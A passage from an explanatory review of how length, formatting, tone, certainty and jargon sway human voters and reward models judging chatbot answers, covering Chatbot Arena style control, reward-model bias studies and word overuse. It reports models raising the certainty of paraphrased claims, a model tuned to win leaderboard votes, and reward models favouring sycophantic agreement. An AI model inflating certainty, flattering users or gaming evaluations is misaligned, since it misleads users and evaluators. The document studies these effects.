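*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with about 400 people in which neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how far it persuaded them. The researchers varied how warm the chatbot was and whether it tailored its answers to the user, but they did not vary length on its own. Tailoring added only 21 words on average, so the differences in length were probably too small to rule out an effect like the one Steyvers and colleagues found. Being persuaded by an answer also differs from estimating whether it is correct.

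### Polished and original text

Many people now ask a model to polish their writing, and comparing the original with the polished version is another way to test the effect of wording. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve passages from research papers published in 2022, when few could have been influenced by ChatGPT. Twenty language technology researchers then compared 200 originals with their polished versions. Two researchers judged each pair without being told which version was which.

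Ratings averaged 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, on a scale where 0 meant no preference and 2 meant a strong preference for the polished version. The trustworthiness result could be due to chance. Raters disagreed most about authenticity and trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the originals and others the polished versions. Most of the five participants interviewed afterwards expressed negative views of model-assisted writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it.

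The higher clarity ratings may not be inflated, since some prompts asked the model for more readable or more coherent text, and it may have succeeded. Polished passages in the larger collection tended to use longer and more complex words, which made essays less impressive in Oppenheimer's experiments. But Oppenheimer mechanically replaced words with their longest synonyms, whereas a language model can choose words that fit and improve the sentence around them. Inflation would be easier to recognise in the trustworthiness ratings, because polishing a passage does not make the research behind it more reliable. The study found little or no effect on those ratings, but the model also often removed references, which could have given readers a good reason to trust the passages less.

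In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of abstracts from machine learning papers: the original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from 2024), and a version Llama wrote from the full paper. The 69 readers, who knew the field, rated the edited versions most favourably for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness.

Smoother prose may not fully explain the ratings of the edited abstracts. The researchers told one group of readers how each abstract had been produced, and those readers may have liked the idea of a human author with some help from a model. The editing prompt also told the model to state the paper's aims, results and conclusions, so the edited version may have been more informative. Smooth machine-written prose was evidently not enough to win readers over. The abstracts written entirely by the model got the lowest ratings,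 even though readers who had to guess the source could not reliably recognise them.

Rewriting can also change how certain a text sounds, even when the user asks only for a paraphrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiology report described lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Another model compared the certainty of each original with that of its paraphrase, and its judgements matched the average human judgement more closely than a typical individual's did.

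The level of certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases when the models paraphrased scientific findings, and in up to 75% when they rewrote the findings as newspaper copy. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes could also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

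When an experiment uses a model to vary wording while keeping the substance fixed, the model may also change how certain a claim is. A polished version that turns "may cause" into "causes" makes a stronger claim, and raters who prefer it may be responding to the claim as well as the prose. Belem and colleagues found that better prompts reduced these changes but did not eliminate them, so researchers still have to compare the certainty of the two versions before showing them to raters.

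## Style effects in Chatbot Arena votes

Public votes provide far more data on style than these experiments do. Caoui (2025) reports in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that visitors to Chatbot Arena had cast more than 4.2 million votes on answers to their own questions by October 2025. However, the two answers in each vote come from different models, so they differ in content as well as wording. The site's operators have tried to separate the effects of content and style with style control, which adjusts statistically for length and formatting.

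### From votes to a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and is now called Arena. Chiang and colleagues explain that the site picks two models at random and names them only after the vote, which keeps a model's reputation from influencing the result. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company discards conversations in which users try to make a model identify itself, and limits how often the most common prompts count. It also removes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

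For each remaining vote, analysts record +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths that best predict which side won. Models can share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap.

Chatbot Arena pairs models at random, which makes its votes a fair test of which models voters prefer. But a model's rating reflects everything voters reward, so a model can raise its rating by writing longer answers as well as more accurate ones.

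### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published an adjustment in *Does style matter?*. It added four terms to the regression, for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

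Here *β* is a model's strength, *z<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between the answers on style feature *k*, and *γ<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that feature. For length, the calculation starts from a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

If answer A has 520 tokens and answer B has 500, the ratio is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but the ratio is about 17 times as large for the short answers, where A is twice as long as B. LMSYS then rescaled the ratios to compare the weights of different features.

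The regression estimates each model's strength and the style weights together. If the same two models meet repeatedly and each tends to win when its answer is longer than usual for that pairing, length gets a positive weight. A model that usually writes long answers then loses the part of its score that the regression attributes to length.

The table shows the weights LMSYS found in 2024, using all four features, only the formatting features, or only length.

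| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. Assuming each unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for this kind of rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models, while one with one standard deviation more lists would win less than 51%.

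When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists probably included the effect of length. Any feature missing from the regression can distort the other weights in this way.

### How the 2024 ranking changed

Style control moved some models a long way. The models below are now old, but they show how the adjustment works.

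| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models originally shared sixth place. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth and Grok-2 mini was eighteenth. On prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

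Length had the largest weight, but controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length did. The effect on a model's rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. The largest tone weight in magnitude was −0.043, for negative replies, and the weight for emoji was −0.004.

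Simple win rates showed larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while negative answers beat neutral ones 36% of the time. Unlike the regression weights, these figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so they may partly reflect friendlier models also being better.

Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. One possible reason is that the tone labels may also reflect whether an answer is right. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, the model bluntly and correctly told a user that Egypt had never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. In its example of a negative answer, the model criticised a riddle's wording and then got the answer wrong. These examples show that tone and correctness can overlap, but two examples can't explain the pattern.

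### The leaderboard now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The tracking website LLM Reference lists the style-controlled version as the default view of the October 28, 2026 text leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena made the version without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

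Arena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had given the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias when it began counting these votes in May.

The April 2025 style weights appear to be the latest that LMArena has published as numbers. Its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released that summer with 140,000 conversations, plots newer weights and describes them as fairly stable. For style control, that dataset includes only token and formatting counts, which suggests that the standard adjustment did not yet cover tone. Outsiders can calculate weights from the released votes using LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*.

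### Llama 4 and tuning for votes

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental appeared on the leaderboard. It differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the public version to the site and tightened its policies. Arena's current policy limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available.

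Caoui compared the answers of nine Meta models, including the public version of Maverick and an experimental version tuned for votes, adjusting for topic and date. The experimental version wrote the longest answers and most often used a positive tone, but it scored lowest on a measure of complex vocabulary. Its rank fell when LMArena controlled for style and tone.

Caoui estimated that the experimental version was still more popular than the public one after he adjusted for length, formatting, reading difficulty and tone. Its answers may have been better, or the tuning may have added something else that voters liked and he did not measure.

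Meta had also tested many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 before the Llama 4 release and reported that some developers could choose which scores to publish. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good a model is, even if all the versions are equally good. It also favours whatever style happened to win votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on similar questions. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may reflect better answers as well as a more popular style. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed some of the paper's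 other figures, including the share of open models.

### Votes during ordinary conversations

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, runs a similar leaderboard called Showdown. Users chat with a model they choose, and Showdown occasionally offers them a second, anonymous answer to compare. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw win rates, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between models that write long answers and models that write short ones.

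Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because its answers often had no formatting.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, in which case waiting time would be another misleading cue. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, which can improve their answers. Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts, although not consistently on easier ones. Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh, and part of that drop may come from removing a real advantage.

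### Reading difficulty and confidence

Caoui tested more features of wording than the leaderboards do. He used English-language votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025, about 85,000 of them in the main estimates. He measured reading difficulty with two standard formulas. One, the SMOG index, uses the number of words with three or more syllables to estimate the years of education a text requires.

In a simple analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, voters slightly preferred answers with more complex words. The preference became too small to distinguish from chance when the analysis allowed tastes to vary between people and questions. A voter with average tastes would choose an answer that required about four more years of education to understand over an otherwise equal one roughly 50.3% of the time.

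This average combines tasks with different effects. Complex wording was associated with more votes in mathematics and coding, but with fewer for most requests for practical guidance. Even in mathematics and coding, the average effect would change a 50% chance of winning by less than two percentage points.

These results do not isolate jargon. The SMOG index classifies words by syllable count, so "unfortunately" counts as complex while "quark" and "lepton" do not. Voters may also have preferred complex wording on technical questions because it was more precise. The leaderboards' style controls do not measure jargon either, so if voters reward it, the reward remains in a model's style-controlled score unless the measured features happen to capture it.

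Caoui also had a language model label each answer as assertive, tentative or neutral. Tentative answers would win about 45% of votes against otherwise equal neutral ones, and assertive answers about 49%. Wu and colleagues similarly found in an experiment that hedging made answers less persuasive, but added assertiveness gave no advantage over neutral wording. Caoui's result gives less support to the idea that people simply reward confidence. However, the assertive category included direct advice such as "You should do X", which some users may dislike for reasons unrelated to certainty.

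Arena's voters are also unusual. Caoui says they include many researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice differences that most chatbot users would miss.

### When longer answers are better

The main weakness of style control is that longer answers may win because they contain more useful information. LMSYS acknowledged this, noting that writing out the steps for a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better.

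Votes alone cannot distinguish a preference for padding from a preference for useful content, as the invented figures below illustrate. In both cases, model A's answers are one unit longer than model B's, and the models are otherwise equal. The extra text is padding that voters like in the first case and useful content in the second.

| Invented case | Bonus for length itself | Bonus for extra content | Estimated weight for length | A's share of votes | A's share after style control |
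|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters like padding | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 56% | 50% |
| Voters like the content | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 56% | 50% |

The votes are identical in both cases, so the regression makes the same adjustment. In the first case it correctly removes inflation, but in the second it removes an advantage that A deserved.

The regression includes a separate strength for each model, so the weight for length does not rise merely because strong models write longer answers. But as Caoui points out, a given model's longer answers may be better than its shorter ones. The regression would then overestimate how much voters like length itself. If models instead ramble when they don't know the answer, their longer answers will tend to be worse, and the regression will underestimate this preference.

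The estimated effect also depends on the statistical model. In Caoui's simplest version, an answer about 1,200 tokens longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 52% of the votes. In the version that allowed tastes to vary, it would win about 67% from a voter with average tastes. Tastes were assumed to follow a normal distribution, and they varied enough that about a quarter of voters would prefer the shorter answer on a typical question. A leaderboard that uses one weight for everyone cannot reflect this variation.

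### What a randomised test would add

Arena randomises which models a voter sees, but not the length or wording of their answers. To test the effect of length, researchers could write two versions of the same answer, one longer but with the same information, and randomly choose which one each voter sees against a given rival. They could then attribute any difference in win rates beyond chance to the extra words, but would first have to check that those words added no useful content.

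Such a test would not need many votes by Arena's standards. If the two versions competed directly, about 550 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a 56% share for the longer one. Detecting a 52% share would take about 4,900.

In its 2024 post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS said it planned to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena's current copy of the post still lists them as future work, and the company does not appear to have published any. The closest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants were more confident in the same answer when its explanation was longer. This makes it likely that some of the preference for length in public votes is inflation, but their participants judged whether exam and trivia answers were correct rather than choosing between two chatbots.

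## Jargon in preference datasets and reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of jargon more directly than public votes, which cannot isolate it. They produced a technical and a plain version of an answer to each of 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then compared people's choices with reward models' scores. People usually chose the plain version, but the reward models scored the technical one higher almost half the time.

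### Rewriting an answer twice

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered each question. The researchers told it to rewrite the answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" for technically proficient readers, then to rewrite that version in simple language for non-experts. They compared the two rewrites, as in the earlier exercise example.

This procedure comes from *RATE* (2024), which includes an example of the error that the second rewrite prevents. The feature being tested was whether a text began with a vowel. One text that began with a vowel also contained typos, and a reward model scored it −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only those two texts would attribute the two-point increase to the consonant. When the language model rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel,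 the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference.

Rewriting twice keeps the polish equal but doesn't guarantee equal content. GPT-4o was told to change nothing else when it changed an answer's length, but not when it changed the jargon. It also simplified the plain version for non-experts instead of only removing jargon. The pairs therefore compare writing for specialists with writing for lay readers, which is a bigger difference than a few technical terms.

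### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures. For pair *i*, let *m<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the reward model gives the jargon version the higher score and 0 if it does not. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if most human raters prefer the jargon version and 0 if they do not. Over *N* pairs,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

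The skew rate is how often the model chooses jargon, and replacing *m<sub>i</sub>* with *h<sub>i</sub>* gives the same figure for people. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree. Here are five invented pairs:

| Invented pair | Reward model's choice | Human majority's choice | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jargon | Jargon | No |
| 2 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
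| 3 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 4 | Jargon | Plain | Yes |
| 5 | Plain | Plain | No |

The model's skew is 80% (4/5), the human skew is 20%, and the miscalibration rate is 60%. If people had chosen jargon only in pair 5 instead of pair 1, both skews would stay the same, but the model and the majority would disagree on all five pairs. A model can therefore choose jargon as often as people do, but in different pairs.

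### People chose the plain version

Three people from the recruitment website Prolific judged each pair. Each chose the better answer or called a tie, and wrote a short justification. Nobody judged more than three pairs in a study. The researchers dropped pairs with tied or fully split votes, which left 91 of the 100 jargon pairs.

The majority preferred the jargon version in 19 of these 91 pairs (20.9%). The 95% confidence interval is wide because there are so few pairs, but it runs from about 14% to 30%, well below half.

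Majority voting makes a shared preference look stronger than it is in individual raters. If each rater independently chose the plain version 70% of the time, the majority would choose it 78% of the time. Individual raters therefore probably chose jargon closer to 30% of the time.

The raters also agreed less than the 77.3% average agreement for jargon suggests. That average counts a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. If each rater had chosen the plain text 70% of the time, regardless of the pair, the average would have been about 79%. This comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie, but it provides no evidence that they agreed on which answers were better with jargon rather than just sharing a general dislike of it.

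### Reward models were close to indifferent

The researchers then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, ranging from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. On average, these chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, 26.6 percentage points more often than people did. A gap that size is very unlikely to be chance. The models' 47.5% rate is too close to 50% to show a preference either way, so the gap comes from the human raters' dislike of jargon, which the models' scores did not reflect.

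The models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. This sounds like a systematic conflict, but it is about what chance would produce. If the models' choices had no connection with people's, the expected rate of disagreement would be

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.485$$

The models' scores barely predicted which version of a given answer people would prefer. A rule that always chose the plain version would have differed from the majority's choice only 20.9% of the time.

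Bharadwaj and colleagues treat human preferences as the target, so a good reward model would choose the answer with jargon about 21% of the time. That target makes sense if the score is meant to measure usefulness to ordinary readers. If the score is meant to measure only accuracy, and both versions state the same facts, the reward models are closer to the ideal than the human raters are.

The researchers also used three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge pairs of answers. The models' judgments differed most from people's on long answers and on vague ones, which make many broad claims with little detail.

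### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark whether each answer in 2,500 of its pairs contained jargon. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was the preferred one 54.4% of the time. They describe these preferences as human and suggest that the imbalance led the reward models to rely on jargon.

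The figure's precision depends on how many of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for three possible counts of such pairs.

| Pairs in which only one answer has jargon | Interval around 54.4% |
|---|---|
| 250 | 48% to 61% |
| 500 | 50% to 59% |
| 1,000 | 51% to 57% |

It takes about 500 such pairs, a fifth of the sample, to rule out an even split.

A bigger problem is that people made few of these choices. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward* how they assembled the collection from existing datasets. The figures below are for its first release.

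| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about refusals |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues list WildGuardMix as labelled by humans, but they built its preference pairs by rule. They ranked a refusal above an answer when the request was harmful, and below it when the request was harmless. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that the labels used for this rule came largely from GPT-4. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the type of label. Nobody compared a technical answer with a plain one to create these pairs.

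The reward models used a second release of about 77,000 pairs, from which Liu, Zeng and colleagues had removed some Magpie questions that overlapped with a common test. A random sample of 2,500 of these pairs would include about 235 with human ratings. Even if all 235 differed in jargon, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 6 points, more than the 4.4 points by which jargon answers exceeded an even split. The 54.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of what human raters prefer. It mostly reflects the preferences of ArmoRM, which scored five answers to each Magpie question, with the highest-scoring answer used as the winner and the lowest as the loser.

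The imbalance may not be a bias, because about 64% of the Magpie pairs concern mathematics or coding, where a good answer often needs technical terms. Caoui likewise found that complex wording was associated with more Arena votes on technical questions.

### How a small imbalance could grow

A reward model can in principle turn a slight lean in its data into a strong preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the first step, from raters' choices to a biased reward, for answers that agree with the user. For jargon, under the Bradley–Terry model, if technical wording were the only relevant difference between two answers, winning 54.4% of the time would correspond to a bonus of

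$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

This bonus of 0.18 is less than half the 0.4 in the earlier example, but the skew rate depends only on which version scores higher, not by how much. If the two versions otherwise scored the same, even this bonus would make the jargon version win every time. Other differences between the versions would hide some of the effect. The table is based on the assumption that these differences follow a normal curve centred on zero.

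| Standard deviation of other score differences | Pairs in which the jargon version scores higher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 57% |

The mechanism is sound, but the measured skew for jargon was 47.5%, lower than any figure in the table. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. They cite average correlations, across five features, of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. Those averages do not show that the models amplified jargon in particular. On these numbers, the gap between models and people arose mainly because people rejected jargon in the controlled pairs.

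When reward models favor a feature more often in controlled pairs than the training data does, this is not necessarily an error. For example, answers with lists or similar formatting beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time in the training sample, while reward models chose them 89.5% of the time in the controlled pairs, and people chose them about as often as the models did. When two answers differ in little else, a modest preference decides more of the choices, for people as well as models. The preference for formatting also seems widely shared. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models.

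Reward models can respond to much smaller changes in wording. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied sentences that draw a contrast with "rather than". Raters modestly favoured answers containing the phrase, most strongly in datasets with human ratings, although those answers may have differed in other ways. All four reward models in the study scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it, and the clause's length and tone did not fully explain the difference. Part of the higher score may be deserved, because the clause adds some content.

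### Why these raters may have disliked jargon

Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but Bharadwaj's raters often rejected jargon. Nobody has tested the possible reasons for this difference against each other.

GPT-4o's answers were probably fairly complete, so there would be few gaps that a technical term could seem to fill. The rewriting also replaced plain words, and doing that lowered satisfaction with complete explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. This account is the simplest because it predicts the result without assuming anything special about the raters. The contrast between specialist and lay writing would have strengthened the effect, since the raters were members of the public who chose the better answer overall.

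Another possible explanation is that the change was conspicuous. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is isolated in a pair than when mixed with other differences. This fits their results for length, where people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, although longer answers tend to win Arena votes. A rater who sees two nearly identical answers can easily tell that one is padded. But conspicuousness can't fully explain the results, because people liked structured answers, which also stood out. In the neuroscience experiments, the effect was also larger when participants saw material both with and without references to the brain.

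Having to justify their choices in writing may also have affected which answers raters chose, because clarity is easier to defend as a reason than sounding expert. Still, many people in the neuroscience experiments openly cited the mention of the brain as their reason, so having to give a reason does not always discourage people from choosing an answer because it sounds expert. An experiment could settle much of this by adding circular answers to the set, showing some raters one answer at a time, and asking only half of the raters for reasons.

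### Training on pairs in which jargon loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer in technical language. The chosen answer was unchanged and still labeled as preferred. They made 750 such pairs, added 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too artificial, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

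They made similar pairs for the other features. The table shows the changes in percentage points. A fall in miscalibration means closer agreement with people. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's opinions.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
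| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. It rose for sycophancy and structure, but chance could explain both increases. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection. This is plausible because the original models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured ones about equally often, so lowering those rates could only move the models away from human preferences.

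For jargon, the skew fell to about 22%, almost the same as the human figure of 20.9%, but agreement on individual pairs shows that the repair was incomplete.

| Model | Chooses jargon | Disagrees with people | Expected if its choices were unrelated to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 47.5% | Over 50% | 48.5% |
| After the repair | About 22% | Over 33% | 33.5% |
| Always chooses plain text | 0% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

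The repaired models chose jargon about as rarely as people did, but they showed little sign of having learned which jargon-laden answers people liked. They could hardly have learned this from the extra pairs, because the jargon-laden answer was the rejected one in every pair. Some of the remaining disagreement between the models and people is probably unavoidable, because the raters agreed only weakly with one another about particular pairs.

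GPT-4o wrote the jargon in both the training pairs and the test, so the results do not show how the repaired models treat technical terms that a person or another language model would use. GPT-4o had also rewritten every losing answer in the added training pairs, while most of the winning answers came from Llama models, so a reward model could have lowered its loss by penalising GPT-4o's general style. The test would not reveal such a penalty, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of each test answer.

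In a final experiment, the researchers combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. Jargon skew fell to just over 23%, and length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank better answers above worse ones, dropped by only about 0.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is a coarse measure of a reward model's usefulness.

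### Persistent biases in newer reward models

More data has not removed these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from the series that succeeded those in Bharadwaj's study. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the newer series was trained on 26 million selected pairs, over 300 times as many as the original collection. Fein and colleagues did not test jargon, but their results show what can happen when developers try to remove a bias from wording.

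One test of length bias used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer both correct versions to the wrong one equally often. DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish the shorter correct answer from the wrong one but often chose the wordy correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. A similar overcorrection for jargon would penalise technical answers even where the terms are necessary.

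Given two wrong answers that differed only in hedging, all five models also preferred the one stated directly to the one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began with that hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then tried a fix that needs no further training. A reward model represents text as a long list of numbers before scoring it. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, treated the difference between the two averages as a direction representing hedging, and removed each answer's component along that direction. This reduced length and hedging biases in all the models, and answer-position bias in some, with little change in accuracy on a general test.

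The simple repair did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models endorsed it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less willing to agree with users who were right. The repair may or may not work for jargon. Technical vocabulary is easy to detect, which favours a simple repair, but it may be so closely tied to correctness in mathematics and coding that removing the jargon bias would make the models worse at judging correctness.

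A repair that passes its tests may only replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that three outcomes can look identical on any fixed set of test answers: the repair works, it shifts the reward model's reliance to another feature, or it overcorrects. To tell these apart, researchers need to check several features at once in the answers a language model produces when it optimises for the repaired scores. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repair methods and found this evidence reported for none of them. Bharadwaj's tests also used fixed answers, and the published comparison for the combined repair covers only length, jargon and vagueness. A reward model that has stopped rewarding jargon might therefore have started to rely more on confidence or flattery.

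## What training on ratings does to the wording of answers

A biased reward model affects readers only if the language model trained on it learns to write differently. Researchers look for this change by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after post-training. Post-training usually combines training on following instructions with training on preference data, so a difference between the two versions doesn't prove that raters caused it. A change in style also doesn't prove that answers have become more misleading. To test that, researchers need people to judge answers already known to be right or wrong.

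### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why chatbots use words such as "delve" far more often than people do. They took nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, continue each one from its midpoint. The post-trained version used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the base version. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. A few words are on the list by accident, such as "radar", which is there because some of the abstracts were about radar.

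They then tested whether people prefer text containing these words. Llama wrote hundreds of short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. The researchers discarded any that contained notorious words such as "realm", then paired the abstract that used the overused words most heavily with the one that used them least. They kept 30 pairs in which the two abstracts were almost equal in length. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in that region.

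Nearly half the participants failed attention or other quality checks, and excluding them left 4,039 choices. People chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score bonus of about 0.1.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance if every choice counts as independent evidence, but there were only 30 pairs, and some abstracts may have been better for reasons unrelated to these words. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs and between people, also gave 52.4%. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. Juzek and Ward describe this result as significant, but the test they report compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%.

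Juzek and Ward's explanation fits "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, worst of all. When the abstract with more overused words included "nuanced", people chose that abstract 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put readers off, though they had not planned this comparison.

Even if the slight preference is real, nobody trained a model on these choices to test whether they lead to the overuse. Most of the words are also general academic vocabulary, not jargon. The researchers suspect that raters who skim unfamiliar text treat such words as a sign of quality, which would inflate ratings, but their experiment cannot separate this from the effects of age or dialect.

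### Style before and after post-training

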